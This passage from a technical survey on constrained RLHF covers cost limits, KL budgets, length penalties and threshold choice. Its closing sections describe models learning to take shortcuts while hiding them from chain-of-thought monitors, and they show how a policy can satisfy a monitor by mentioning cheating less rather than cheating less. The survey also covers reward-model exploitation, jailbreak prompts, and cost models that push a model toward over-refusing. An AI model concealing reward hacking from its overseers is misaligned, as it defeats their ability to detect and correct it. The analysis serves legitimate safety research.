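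Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B with five limits on average cost, using 72,000 training samples and a large held-out set. On the held-out data, models trained with Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while those trained with HC-RLHF met all five. They did only one run per limit, and a miss on the held-out data could also mean that training never reached the limit.

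A policy that meets a limit on held-out prompts from the same source can still exceed it when the mix of prompts changes. The HC-RLHF guarantee assumes that this mix stays the same after training, but people who want harmful answers will look for prompts that produce them. Suppose a policy gives harmful answers to 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 30% of attacks. If attacks make up 1% of prompts, the overall rate is 0.8%, which meets a limit of 1%. If attacks rise to 10% of prompts, the rate is about 3.5%, although the policy hasn't changed. Separate limits for ordinary prompts and known attacks would have exposed this weakness during training.

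The measured effect of attacks can be much larger. When Pandit and colleagues tried 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, Safe RLHF gave 98 unsafe responses and their system gave 14. However, they scored the responses with the same cost model they had used to train their system, with jailbreak examples in its training data. The test shows that Safe RLHF's average limit gave little protection against these attacks, but it probably overstates the advantage of their method.

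GPT-4o-mini, acting as an independent judge, compared RAD's and Safe RLHF's responses to HarmBench, a public set of adversarial prompts. When RAD put all its weight on the worst responses, GPT-4o-mini rated RAD's response less harmful in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Two versions of RAD with weights that rise gradually toward the worst responses did better, winning about 30% and 28% of comparisons and losing about 20%. This is modest evidence that giving the worst responses more weight helps with unfamiliar prompts, but a win rate doesn't show whether either model still met its limit.

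Setting the multiplier after training doesn't avoid the problem. Chittepu and colleagues, who calibrate it on a small set of prompts, warn that the result may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and the ones users send. But recalibrating when the prompts change takes little compute.

HC-RLHF's final test can check a model trained in any way, including with fixed weights or conditional rewards. But the developer needs fresh prompts for each attempt and must count the attempts, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a policy over the limit will pass. If a policy slightly over the limit has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

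### Limits that are too strict

Setting a stricter limit leaves room for this uncertainty, but it can make a model refuse harmless requests. HC-RLHF tightens the limit automatically, by $K(\delta)$ times the standard deviation of the costs. With a batch of 64, 4,000 test prompts and its recommended coefficients, $K(\delta)$ is about 0.69 for $\delta = 0.1$. If the standard deviation is 1.8, a policy must reach an average cost of about −1.2 during training to satisfy a limit of zero.

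The margin did not make the model less helpful in the HC-RLHF experiments. GPT-4 found HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. A stricter limit cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so this result, like RePO's, probably reflects how well the Safe RLHF baseline was trained.

A cost model that flags harmless answers as unsafe makes any limit stricter than it looks. Pandit and colleagues report that Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. One flagged answer told a novelist to call a locksmith because a lock can't be picked without a lockpick.

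Their figure is hard to reconcile with the RePO experiments, in which a cost model from the same project rated 90.6% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe. The prompts differed, but the gap between 91% and 9% is so large that a difference in the scale or sign of the scores seems a plausible explanation.

Pandit and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the strictness. Five responses to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that ranking can raise a safe response's cost above zero merely because the others are safer. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison also includes the safety labels of both responses. If all the responses were safe and the one ranked least safe had a positive cost, the labels would lower that cost more than the comparisons raised it. So if the model can fit each score separately, ranking safe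 responses against each other can't explain the strictness.

Rectified and yes-or-no costs help here, as they do with averages. In the earlier example, the useful answer has a cost of −2 and the refusal has a cost of −6. Rectification makes both costs zero, so the refusal loses the extra credit that a fixed weight on the raw cost would give it, and the more helpful answer always scores higher. A conditional reward has the same effect if both responses pass, but with a threshold of −3 the useful answer would fail and get no reward.

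Hounie and colleagues limit refusals explicitly. They keep the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model while requiring

$$\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \;\text{ for unsafe prompts}, \qquad \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \;\text{ for safe prompts},$$

where $y_r$ is a refusal. A policy can no longer satisfy the safety requirement by refusing everything. But someone has to decide in advance which prompts are safe, and a question about picking a lock for a novel could reasonably go on either list.

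## KL divergence, fluency and length as budgets, penalties or objectives

A limit on refusals depends on someone's judgment about which prompts are safe. A program can compute KL divergence and response length without such judgment, and fluency has rough automatic measures. Developers still handle these three quantities in different ways. Some penalize every unit, some set a budget, some minimize the quantity itself, and many have recently stopped controlling KL divergence at all.

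### Steering KL divergence toward a target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles. Runs with the same KL coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target divergence $D^*$ and let the coefficient $\beta$ vary:

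$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_t - D^*}{D^*},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t),$$

where $D_t$ is the latest measured divergence. One experiment used a target of 8 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. At 8.4 nats, the relative error is 0.05 and $\beta$ rises by 0.5%. At 12 nats, the relative error is 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. It can't rise any faster than that, so doubling it takes 35 updates.

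The coefficient behaves like the multiplier on a constraint, with the target as a KL budget. Unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, it doesn't stall near zero, because its percentage change doesn't depend on its current value. It can still adjust too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run where the policy moved far from the initial model despite an adaptive coefficient. The KL term then grew until it dominated the reward, and the reward began to drop midway through training.

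A fixed KL coefficient is simpler, but researchers have to tune it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that human ratings were best with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Those values may not suit another reward model, because the coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

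Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The best policy under a KL penalty then has an average score of $s^2/\beta$ and a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. If $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, both equal 2. A hard budget of 2 nats gives the same policy. Moskovitz and colleagues reverse the problem, which here means minimizing KL divergence while keeping the average score at 2 or more, and this also gives the same policy. The table shows the result if the developer retrains the reward model and all its scores double.

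| Setting left unchanged | New KL divergence | New average score, in the old units |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient of 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Budget of 2 nats | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum KL divergence with an average score of at least 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Rescaling the reward changes the policy learned with a fixed KL penalty coefficient, but not the one learned with a KL budget. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses, which would also make a fixed coefficient easier to reuse.

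A KL budget in nats doesn't show where the reward model is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues object that KL divergence takes no account of which responses resemble the reward model's training data. A tight limit can therefore exclude good responses that the reward model would judge correctly.

### When a KL limit fails to stop reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a more serious problem when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. They treat the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and prove that a policy can then reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true quality stays about the same as the starting model's.

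For example, suppose the reference model produces a response with a mistaken score of 1,000 once in a million attempts. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the average score and uses about 0.006 nats of KL divergence. If a response with a mistaken score of 10,000 appears once in 100 million attempts, raising its probability to one in ten thousand adds the same amount but uses only 0.0008 nats. More extreme errors can therefore take less KL divergence to exploit for the same gain. By contrast, if scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, using 0.006 nats could raise the average by only about 0.11.

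A hard cap on KL divergence or an adaptive target doesn't solve the problem of rare exploits. Kwa and colleagues think that under a cap, the policy would probably give up real quality before it gave up the exploits, because the exploits raise the score more per nat. Minimizing KL divergence subject to a target average score looks even more exposed, since a few extreme scores can reach the target with the least divergence. Moskovitz and colleagues avoided this problem because both of their rewards lay between 0 and 1.

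Real reward models may be safe as well. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat with the reward model Starling-7B, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for text that would get extreme scores. Giving the best text they found as 1% of responses would take more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is reassuring about Starling-7B, but they tested only two reward models and warn that future rewards could have heavier tails. Their positive result for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they doubt holds in practice.

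Developers can prevent unlimited errors by capping each response's score, but not by capping the average score. If a developer passes the average through a sigmoid, the policy gains almost nothing once the average is high, and it does best by exploiting rare errors while otherwise staying close to the reference model. A policy can also exploit a judge with bounded scores, as Wang's experiments with small judges showed.

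### Dropping the KL term

The main reason for a KL limit, to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward, is weaker with automatic checkers because they give bounded scores and make fewer errors. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training recipe based on GRPO, gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It omits the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary.

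Later training reports give other reasons for leaving out the KL term. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models with very long outputs, simply follows DAPO. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the term because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two H100 processors. According to *Learn from the Gap* (2026), many recent projects omit it because of clipping.

The memory argument is sound, but clipping is a poor substitute for a KL penalty because it limits only how far the policy moves on one batch, and those moves can add up. If a token's probability rises by 20% on each batch, which is where clipping usually takes effect, it will be 38 times as high after 20 batches.

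*APO* (2025) tested removing the KL penalty on a model that takes images as well as text. Without the penalty, the model did better on reasoning for most of training. Later its reasoning gradually got worse, which the paper attributes to forgetting. It also did consistently worse on general benchmarks than the model with the penalty, which a developer who looks only at mathematics scores would miss.

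The gain in reasoning may come from a small number of tokens. *FIPO* (2026), which builds on DAPO, reports that reinforcement learning leaves the model's output distribution unchanged at more than 98% of steps. A KL penalty therefore falls mostly on the few places where training changed the distribution, and some of those changes improved the reasoning. Because the changes are so concentrated, a low average divergence can also hide a large change at a few important tokens.

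*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed in one case without its KL term, with errors rising during training. This is weak evidence for keeping a reference model, because the KL term penalized distance from the policy that had generated the batch. The models were also trained from scratch, with a rare reward that came only at the end of each attempt.

When a learned reward has no upper limit, the evidence favors some control on KL divergence, and a budget transfers between reward models better than a fixed coefficient. With a reliable checker, leaving out the KL term is reasonable if the developer also tests abilities that the checker doesn't cover. *expo* (2026) offers a middle option, which is to adjust GRPO's usually fixed coefficient during training. Measuring the divergence is useful even without a penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run with a coefficient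 of 0 in which the divergence from the reference model rose and then wandered, and describes this as healthy.

### Keeping the text readable

Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL term to keep continuations coherent and on topic, and asked people to judge only style. In one experiment, the reward came from a classifier that measured how positive the text was. They note that maximizing this reward without a KL limit would have led to incoherent text. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, which gave it little basis for assigning a low score to a string of compliments that no reviewer would write.

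*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) trains models on several style classifiers at once and discards any run with a final KL divergence above 20. The paper explains that larger values tended to go with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Rewarding fluency directly seems like an obvious alternative, with the reference model's log-probability as the measure. The KL penalty already contains this reward:

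$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] + H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. A reward for likelihood alone keeps the first term and loses the second, so the best policy gives the single most probable response to every prompt. If the reward uses the total log-probability, every extra token lowers it, and very short responses win. If it uses the average per token, a loop can win, because each repetition is easier to predict than the one before.

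Once a response is fluent enough, a threshold gives the model no incentive to make its text even more likely. A developer could require an average log-probability at least as high as that of the reference model's own responses. This would catch jumbled words but not repetitive loops, which are very predictable, so repetition needs its own check.

*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition by dividing each response's compressed size by its original size. Repetitive text has a lower ratio because it compresses well. On school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 0.356 before this training, 0.388 after training with ThinkPrune, which cuts reasoning off at a limit, and 0.423 after training with the paper's own method. The two trained models wrote responses of similar length, so longer text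 compressing better is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

They used this ratio only for evaluation. As a training signal, it would work better as a threshold than as a reward, because a policy that maximized it would drift toward random characters, which hardly compress at all.

Khalifa and colleagues avoid scoring fluency altogether in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). They state the conditions that the text should meet, and look for the distribution that meets them with the smallest KL divergence from the original model:

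$$p = \arg\min_{q}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\phi_i(y)] = \bar\mu_i \;\text{ for each } i,$$

where $a$ is the original model, $\phi_i$ measures a feature of the text and $\bar\mu_i$ is its required average. In their example, every text must be about sports and half must mention a female character.

Suppose 5% of the original model's texts are about sports, and 20% of those mention a female character. The solution removes the texts that aren't about sports and makes each sports text that mentions a female character four times as likely relative to the other sports texts. Its KL divergence from the original model is about 3.2 nats. Within each of the two remaining groups, texts keep their original relative probabilities, so an odd or repetitive text gains no advantage over a normal one in the same group. A reward for sports content would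 instead favor whichever text the classifier scored highest.

This approach suits requirements that a developer can state as shares of the output. It can't directly express the goal of finding the best possible answer to a mathematics problem. For most training runs, the practical choice is between a KL limit, which protects fluency without measuring it, and a separate threshold on repetition when there is no KL term. The preference for these constraints over a fluency reward rests mainly on how such rewards can go wrong, because few experiments compare the two directly.

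Runs without a KL term already commonly use DAPO's penalty on very long responses, which *KTAE* (2025) describes as a way to prevent repetition loops.

### Charging for every token, or only above a limit

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) writes many length-control methods in one form:

$$\hat R(x,y) = C(y) + \lambda(y)\, S(y),$$

where $C$ scores correctness, $S$ scores length and $\lambda$ sets how much length matters for that response. The simplest version subtracts the same amount for every token, which keeps pushing the policy to shorten answers that are already short. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a naive penalty can produce short wrong answers, and rewards brevity only when the answer is right.

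Penalizing every token can work if the penalty depends on difficulty. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) penalizes extra tokens heavily on prompts that the model usually solves and lightly on those it usually fails. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with the length penalty from Kimi k1.5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started with 48.6% accuracy and 10,280 tokens per response. The model trained with the difficulty-based penalty reached 53.4% accuracy using 3,979 tokens per response, while the one trained with the Kimi k1.5 penalty reached only 35.0% using 4,050. Other differences in training may account for part of this gap.

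DAPO penalizes length only near the maximum. *BFS-PO* (2026) gives the usual setting, in which the penalty applies over the last fifth of the token budget. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, a response can use 16,000 without penalty, loses half a point at 18,000 and loses a full point at 20,000. Since a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a correct answer that uses the whole budget still scores higher than a short wrong one.

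The developer can also let the user set the limit. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with prompts that state a maximum length between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. The model first spent about 300 steps learning to match the stated length, then about 100 steps learning to use fewer tokens when possible.

### Adaptive penalties on length

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared a constant length penalty with an adaptive one at the same target lengths. The adaptive penalty's coefficient was a multiplier that started at the constant value. Both versions penalized only the length above the target and clipped the reward at −1, the score of a wrong answer, so wrong answers received no further penalty for being long. The table shows results on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

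| Model and target | Penalty | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| Target of 4,000 | Constant | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| Target of 4,000 | Adaptive | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| 4 billion parameters | Before training | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| Target of 12,000 | Constant | 73.5% | 15,953 |
| Target of 12,000 | Adaptive | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| Target of 8,000 | Constant | 69.9% | 12,072 |
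| Target of 8,000 | Adaptive | 70.1% | 12,042 |

For the first two targets, the adaptive penalty produced shorter and more accurate responses. At the strictest target for the larger model, the two versions had nearly identical results, and both lost more than five points of accuracy. Li, Ma and colleagues tried one constant per target, so a better constant might have closed the other gaps. Test responses exceeded the target in every case, so a length target for training prompts doesn't set the response length on harder prompts.

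Liu, Zhao and colleagues report similar reductions in length with LACONIC. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, and accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. A second model, with a budget of 1,500, went from 9,940 tokens to 2,914 and lost 2.1 points of accuracy. Some of this reduction came from the training setup, which cut off every response at about 4,000 tokens. Ordinary GRPO with the same cutoff and no length penalty brought the first model down to 3,484 tokens, though its responses were still longer and less accurate (48.4%) than LACONIC's.

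Halving the budget from 2,000 to 1,000, with nothing else changed, saved another 819 tokens per response and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. A developer can weigh the lost accuracy against the lower cost of serving the model. Shorter responses also made training steps 19% faster than under ordinary GRPO.

### Making accuracy the constraint

Length can also be the objective rather than the constraint, as in the experiment by Girgis and colleagues that rewarded brevity. Wu and colleagues minimize length and require accuracy to stay close to its level before training. They argue that a fixed accuracy threshold is hard to choose, because one too high prevents any shortening and one too low lets the model skip its reasoning. Their method switches between the two goals without using a multiplier. If accuracy on the current batch is too far below the original model's, the next step improves accuracy,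 and otherwise it shortens responses. A second stage then improves accuracy while holding length near the level already reached.

On two mathematics test sets, this cut the average response from 3,428 to 2,499 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.4%. A primal-dual version reached 2,461 tokens but only 82.3% accuracy. The first stage alone did better, with 84.5% accuracy at 2,550 tokens. Wu and colleagues say that multipliers need careful tuning, so a better-tuned primal-dual version might have matched it.

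The accuracy requirement was not always met. A 4-billion-parameter model used 45% fewer tokens after training, but its test accuracy fell from 65.8% to 63.0%. Average accuracy also didn't show losses on individual problems. Among the school mathematics problems where the smaller model's responses became shorter, accuracy fell on 20% and rose on 24%.

Gao, Li and colleagues give each question its own length budget, which starts at 16,000 tokens. Whenever the model solves the question at least 80% of the time, the budget shrinks by the difference in length between the longest correct response and the median one. If the longest is 6,000 tokens and the median is 2,500, the budget falls from 16,000 to 12,500. If the success rate drops below 80%, the budget returns to 16,000, so hard questions keep their full budget.

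The average response length fell from 10,280 to 3,537 tokens, and accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. Part of the accuracy gain probably came from further training on mathematics rather than the length rule, since several other methods in the comparison also improved accuracy.

### How much the penalty matters

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have paid too much attention to the form of the length penalty. They used the crudest one, a reward of zero for any response over the limit, and looked for other reasons why accuracy fell. Early in training, nearly half the prompts earned no reward on any of their 16 responses, mostly because all 16 were over the limit. They skipped prompts where all or none of the responses earned the reward, raised the upper clipping threshold, and normalized advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group.

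With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote responses more than 70% shorter without losing accuracy. More elaborate penalties, used with the same training recipe, only moved the results along the same trade-off between accuracy and length. Similarly, in multi-task learning, elaborate balancing methods often did no better than a well-tuned sum.

An adaptive multiplier may therefore offer no better trade-off than well-run truncation. But it brings the average training length close to a preset target, which suits a developer with a fixed serving budget. If the developer knows only that accuracy must not fall, minimizing length under an accuracy requirement is a better fit. The evidence is weakest for a uniform penalty on every token.

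A length limit also needs checking on each kind of task. Gao, Li and colleagues found that a limit of 8,000 tokens shortened a small model's answers in mathematics and logic but had little effect on science questions, where its answers already averaged about 6,500 tokens.

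## How practitioners decide which signals to maximize, constrain or leave out

Response length can be a hard limit in one product and barely matter in another, so a developer can't decide how to treat a signal from its name alone. Ramirez and colleagues first ask whether a quantity is a requirement or a preference for the project. They would constrain a requirement, which must stay above, below or within a meaningful threshold, while a preference can go into a weighted sum. They warn against adding constraints merely because the tools exist, and against turning a requirement into a penalty because penalties are easier to optimize.

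### Requirement or preference

A developer can tell a preference from a requirement by asking whether gains elsewhere would make up for a worse score. For example, managers at a bank training a support assistant would accept slightly longer replies if more customers got their problems solved, so length is a preference. They would not accept replies that reveal one customer's balance to another, however many problems the assistant solved, so privacy is a requirement. Length would also become a requirement if the chat window cut off every reply at 300 words.

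Practitioners often need to separate types of harm before they can clearly decide whether to treat each as a constraint or as part of the reward. A bank may consider a leaked balance unacceptable and a curt reply merely undesirable, though one cost model could score both as harm. OpenAI's safe-completion reward makes a similar distinction, since a serious violation cancels the reward and a minor one only reduces it.

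Some requirements don't need a training signal. Ramirez and colleagues advise checking whether the model can be built so that it always meets the requirement, for example with an output layer that can produce only allowed values. With a language model, software can block any token that would break a required format, or stop generation at the maximum length. But a correctly formatted reply can still be wrong, and a reply cut off at the maximum length may lack its conclusion, so training may still have to teach the model to finish in time.

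### Checks before setting a threshold

The experiments on overoptimization suggest asking both whether more of a quantity stays good and whether a higher score for it does. More correct answers are always better, and tests run by a program are hard to pass with a wrong answer, so correctness is the clearest candidate for maximizing. More helpfulness is also better, but a developer who maximizes a reward model's score for it needs to limit that score, for example with a KL limit, a reward that levels off, or a target. More harmlessness stops being better once responses are already safe.

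A threshold also needs units that people understand, such as a share of replies rather than Safe RLHF's average cost of −3. Ramirez and colleagues say that thresholds carry over between models more naturally than penalty coefficients because they define the desired outcome directly. This is true only if the quantity is measured the same way each time. Retraining a cost model can change the meaning of −3, and even a 2,000-token budget allows a different amount of text if the next model splits words differently.

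The measurement must be reliable near the threshold, and overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that. Suppose the bank's classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and misses 10% of real leaks. If the true leak rate is $v$, the measured rate is

$$0.9\,v + 0.02\,(1 - v).$$

A model that never leaks still has a measured leak rate of 2%, because the classifier flags some harmless replies. A measured limit of 1% is therefore out of reach, and the multiplier will keep rising, unless training lowers the share of harmless replies that the classifier flags. A measured limit of 3% is achievable and corresponds to a true rate of about 1.1% if the classifier misses 10% of leaks. If the policy then drifts toward leaks that the classifier doesn't recognize, and the classifier comes to miss 60% of them, the same measured 3% corresponds to a true rate of 2.6%. Practitioners should therefore label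 some responses from late in the run as well as from the start.

Finally, the starting model has to meet the requirement at least some of the time. A developer can check this by sampling its responses. If none comply, GRPO has no compliant response to reinforce, as in the medical experiment where the model rarely referred a patient. The developer then needs better example answers or partial credit before a constraint can help.

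If the weights on the task reward and the constraints must sum to 1, several violated constraints can take most of the total, and the policy may learn almost nothing about the task while it searches for a way to comply. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding a constraint on the success rate in the main task, so that the task can gain weight as the other constraints do.

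These checks sometimes lead to an unexpected choice of what to reward and what to constrain. Girgis and colleagues constrained correctness and rewarded brevity in their mathematics experiment, but a developer who wanted the most accurate model within a serving budget would reward correctness and constrain length.

### Where thresholds come from

Some thresholds come from outside the training team, such as the acceptable safety levels, fairness limits and computing budgets that Ramirez and colleagues mention. A phone's memory limit can be used as it is, but a content policy is usually written in words and has to be turned into a number. "Never reveal account details" implies a limit of zero, but with that limit the constraint's multiplier could only rise, as in RePO. Someone therefore has to choose a rate such as 1% or 0.1%, though the policy doesn't justify either figure. They also have to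 choose the prompts used to measure that rate, which can matter just as much.

Practitioners also often base thresholds on the starting model. Wu and colleagues required accuracy to stay close to its level before training, and Huang and colleagues set their safety targets as improvements over the starting model. Such thresholds are usually reachable, and they protect abilities that the model already has.

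The old level may have been unacceptable, though. If 5% of the bank's original replies leaked account details, "no worse than before" still permits 5%. Losses can also add up over repeated rounds of training. A developer who allows accuracy to fall by one point in each round, and resets the baseline every time, can lose five points in five rounds without breaking the rule.

A preliminary run can serve the same purpose. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work on simulated robots in which researchers first trained with PPO without constraints to learn the typical range of the costs, then chose limits within that range. This avoids absurd limits, but it only shows what an unconstrained policy does, so setting the limit at half of that policy's cost is as arbitrary as setting it at a quarter.

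A developer can also search for the threshold that gives the best results on a held-out evaluation, as Moskovitz and colleagues did to find their proxy points. This method is the best justified because it ties the threshold to an outcome the developer cares about. However, the developer still has to make an arbitrary choice when defining the evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues defined quality as the average of six metrics, so their thresholds still depended on a fixed weighting.

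### Asking for a rate of behavior

Roy and colleagues wanted a threshold that a designer could set without a preliminary run. They worked on video game characters, where a designer often knows how frequently something should happen but not how many reward points to give it.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. The researchers first tried fixed penalties, testing seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all seven runs complied and many also did well on the task. When the terrain requirement was added, only two of 49 runs complied and did well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs both complied and did well.

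The result shows how quickly a grid search becomes impractical, but seven values per weight is a coarse grid. A finer or more selective search might have found a good combination of weights for the three requirements. Language models also start reinforcement learning with many of the desired behaviors, which should make workable weights easier to find. But few developers could afford even 49 training runs of a large model.

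The alternative in the paper gives each step a cost of 1 if a behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Standard reinforcement learning adds up costs over an episode, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$. For a yes-or-no cost, this total is

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right] = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{the behavior occurs}), \qquad Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t,$$

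where the probability refers to a step drawn at random from an episode, with earlier steps more likely. For an episode of 100 steps and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, $Z$ is about 63. A limit of 1% is then a limit of 0.63 on the discounted cost, a figure that nobody would arrive at by intuition. Dividing both sides by $Z$ gives back the 1%. In practice, Roy and colleagues skip the discounting and average the cost over the batch.

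A designer who wants more of a behavior can replace $C$ with $1 - C$. Flipping the sign of an arbitrary cost can turn an incentive to finish an episode early into an incentive to prolong it, because the agent then receives a bonus at every step instead of a penalty. Similarly, a per-token bonus pushes a language model toward longer responses, and a per-token penalty pushes it toward shorter ones.

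Girgis and colleagues later brought these thresholds to GRPO and counted whole responses instead of steps. What is counted matters because a limit of 1% per response allows at least one violation in about 18% of conversations with 20 replies, if violations are independent. The definition of the behavior matters too, since "reveals account details" might or might not include confirming that someone has an account. The developer still has to make these choices, but stating a rate makes them easier to see and dispute.

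### Signals kept out of training

Some signals are most useful when the policy never trains on them. The best-known example is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. If the reasoning mentions a plan to cheat on a test, the monitor can catch it. A developer might also want to penalize such plans during training.

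Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

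| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of language about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the language in the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it had grown.

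Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since a policy can learn more shortcuts in any run where they earn reward. We also can't estimate from one small run how large the effect would be in another model. But the direction of the effect matches theory, and Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

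Replacing the penalty with a constraint would not avoid the problem. Let $h$ be the share of responses that take a shortcut and $q$ the share of those in which the reasoning mentions it, so the monitor measures $m = hq$. With a fixed penalty of weight $w$, the policy follows the gradient

$$\nabla J_R - w\,\nabla m.$$

Under a limit on $m$, training follows $\nabla J_R - \lambda\,\nabla m$. Whenever the multiplier $\lambda$ is positive, both push $m$ down, and neither distinguishes between lowering $h$ and lowering $q$.

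For example, suppose 40% of responses take a shortcut and 90% of those mention it, so the measured rate is 36%. The policy can meet a 10% limit in two simple ways. It can take shortcuts in only 11% of responses and still mention 90% of them, or it can keep taking them in 40% of responses and mention only a quarter. If shortcuts earn task reward, the second option scores higher, so it is the better solution to the constrained problem as written.

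A constraint stops influencing training once the policy is comfortably within the limit, so it may leave more of the signal intact than a permanent penalty would. But if the limit is so loose that the multiplier stays at zero, the constraint has no effect on training, and the developer might as well record the rate instead. A conditional reward that depends on clean-looking reasoning has the same flaw as the penalty. When a monitor finds shortcuts, it is safer to repair the test or the environment so that they no longer earn reward.

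Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward doesn't make it a complete record of what the model thinks (Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). Other parts of development can also make the reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two rough indicators: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. AISI's pre-release testing also indicates that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

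Few developers leave the reasoning entirely alone. Length penalties shorten it, *ReasonXL* rewards it for using the right language, and Faithful GRPO requires it to agree with the answer. These methods don't directly discourage reasoning that reveals a shortcut, so they are probably less damaging than Google's accidental penalty. However, the length experiments mainly measured accuracy and token counts, which don't show whether a monitor could still use the shortened reasoning.

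The argument applies to any measure that a developer relies on to check the result of training. In Wang's experiments with small judges, reference answers that the policy never trained on revealed the collapse in accuracy. An independent harm classifier or a set of fresh attack prompts can serve the same purpose, as long as nobody adds it to the reward. Choosing among checkpoints with such a measure also makes it somewhat less independent, though far less than thousands of training updates on it would.

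### What laboratories disclose

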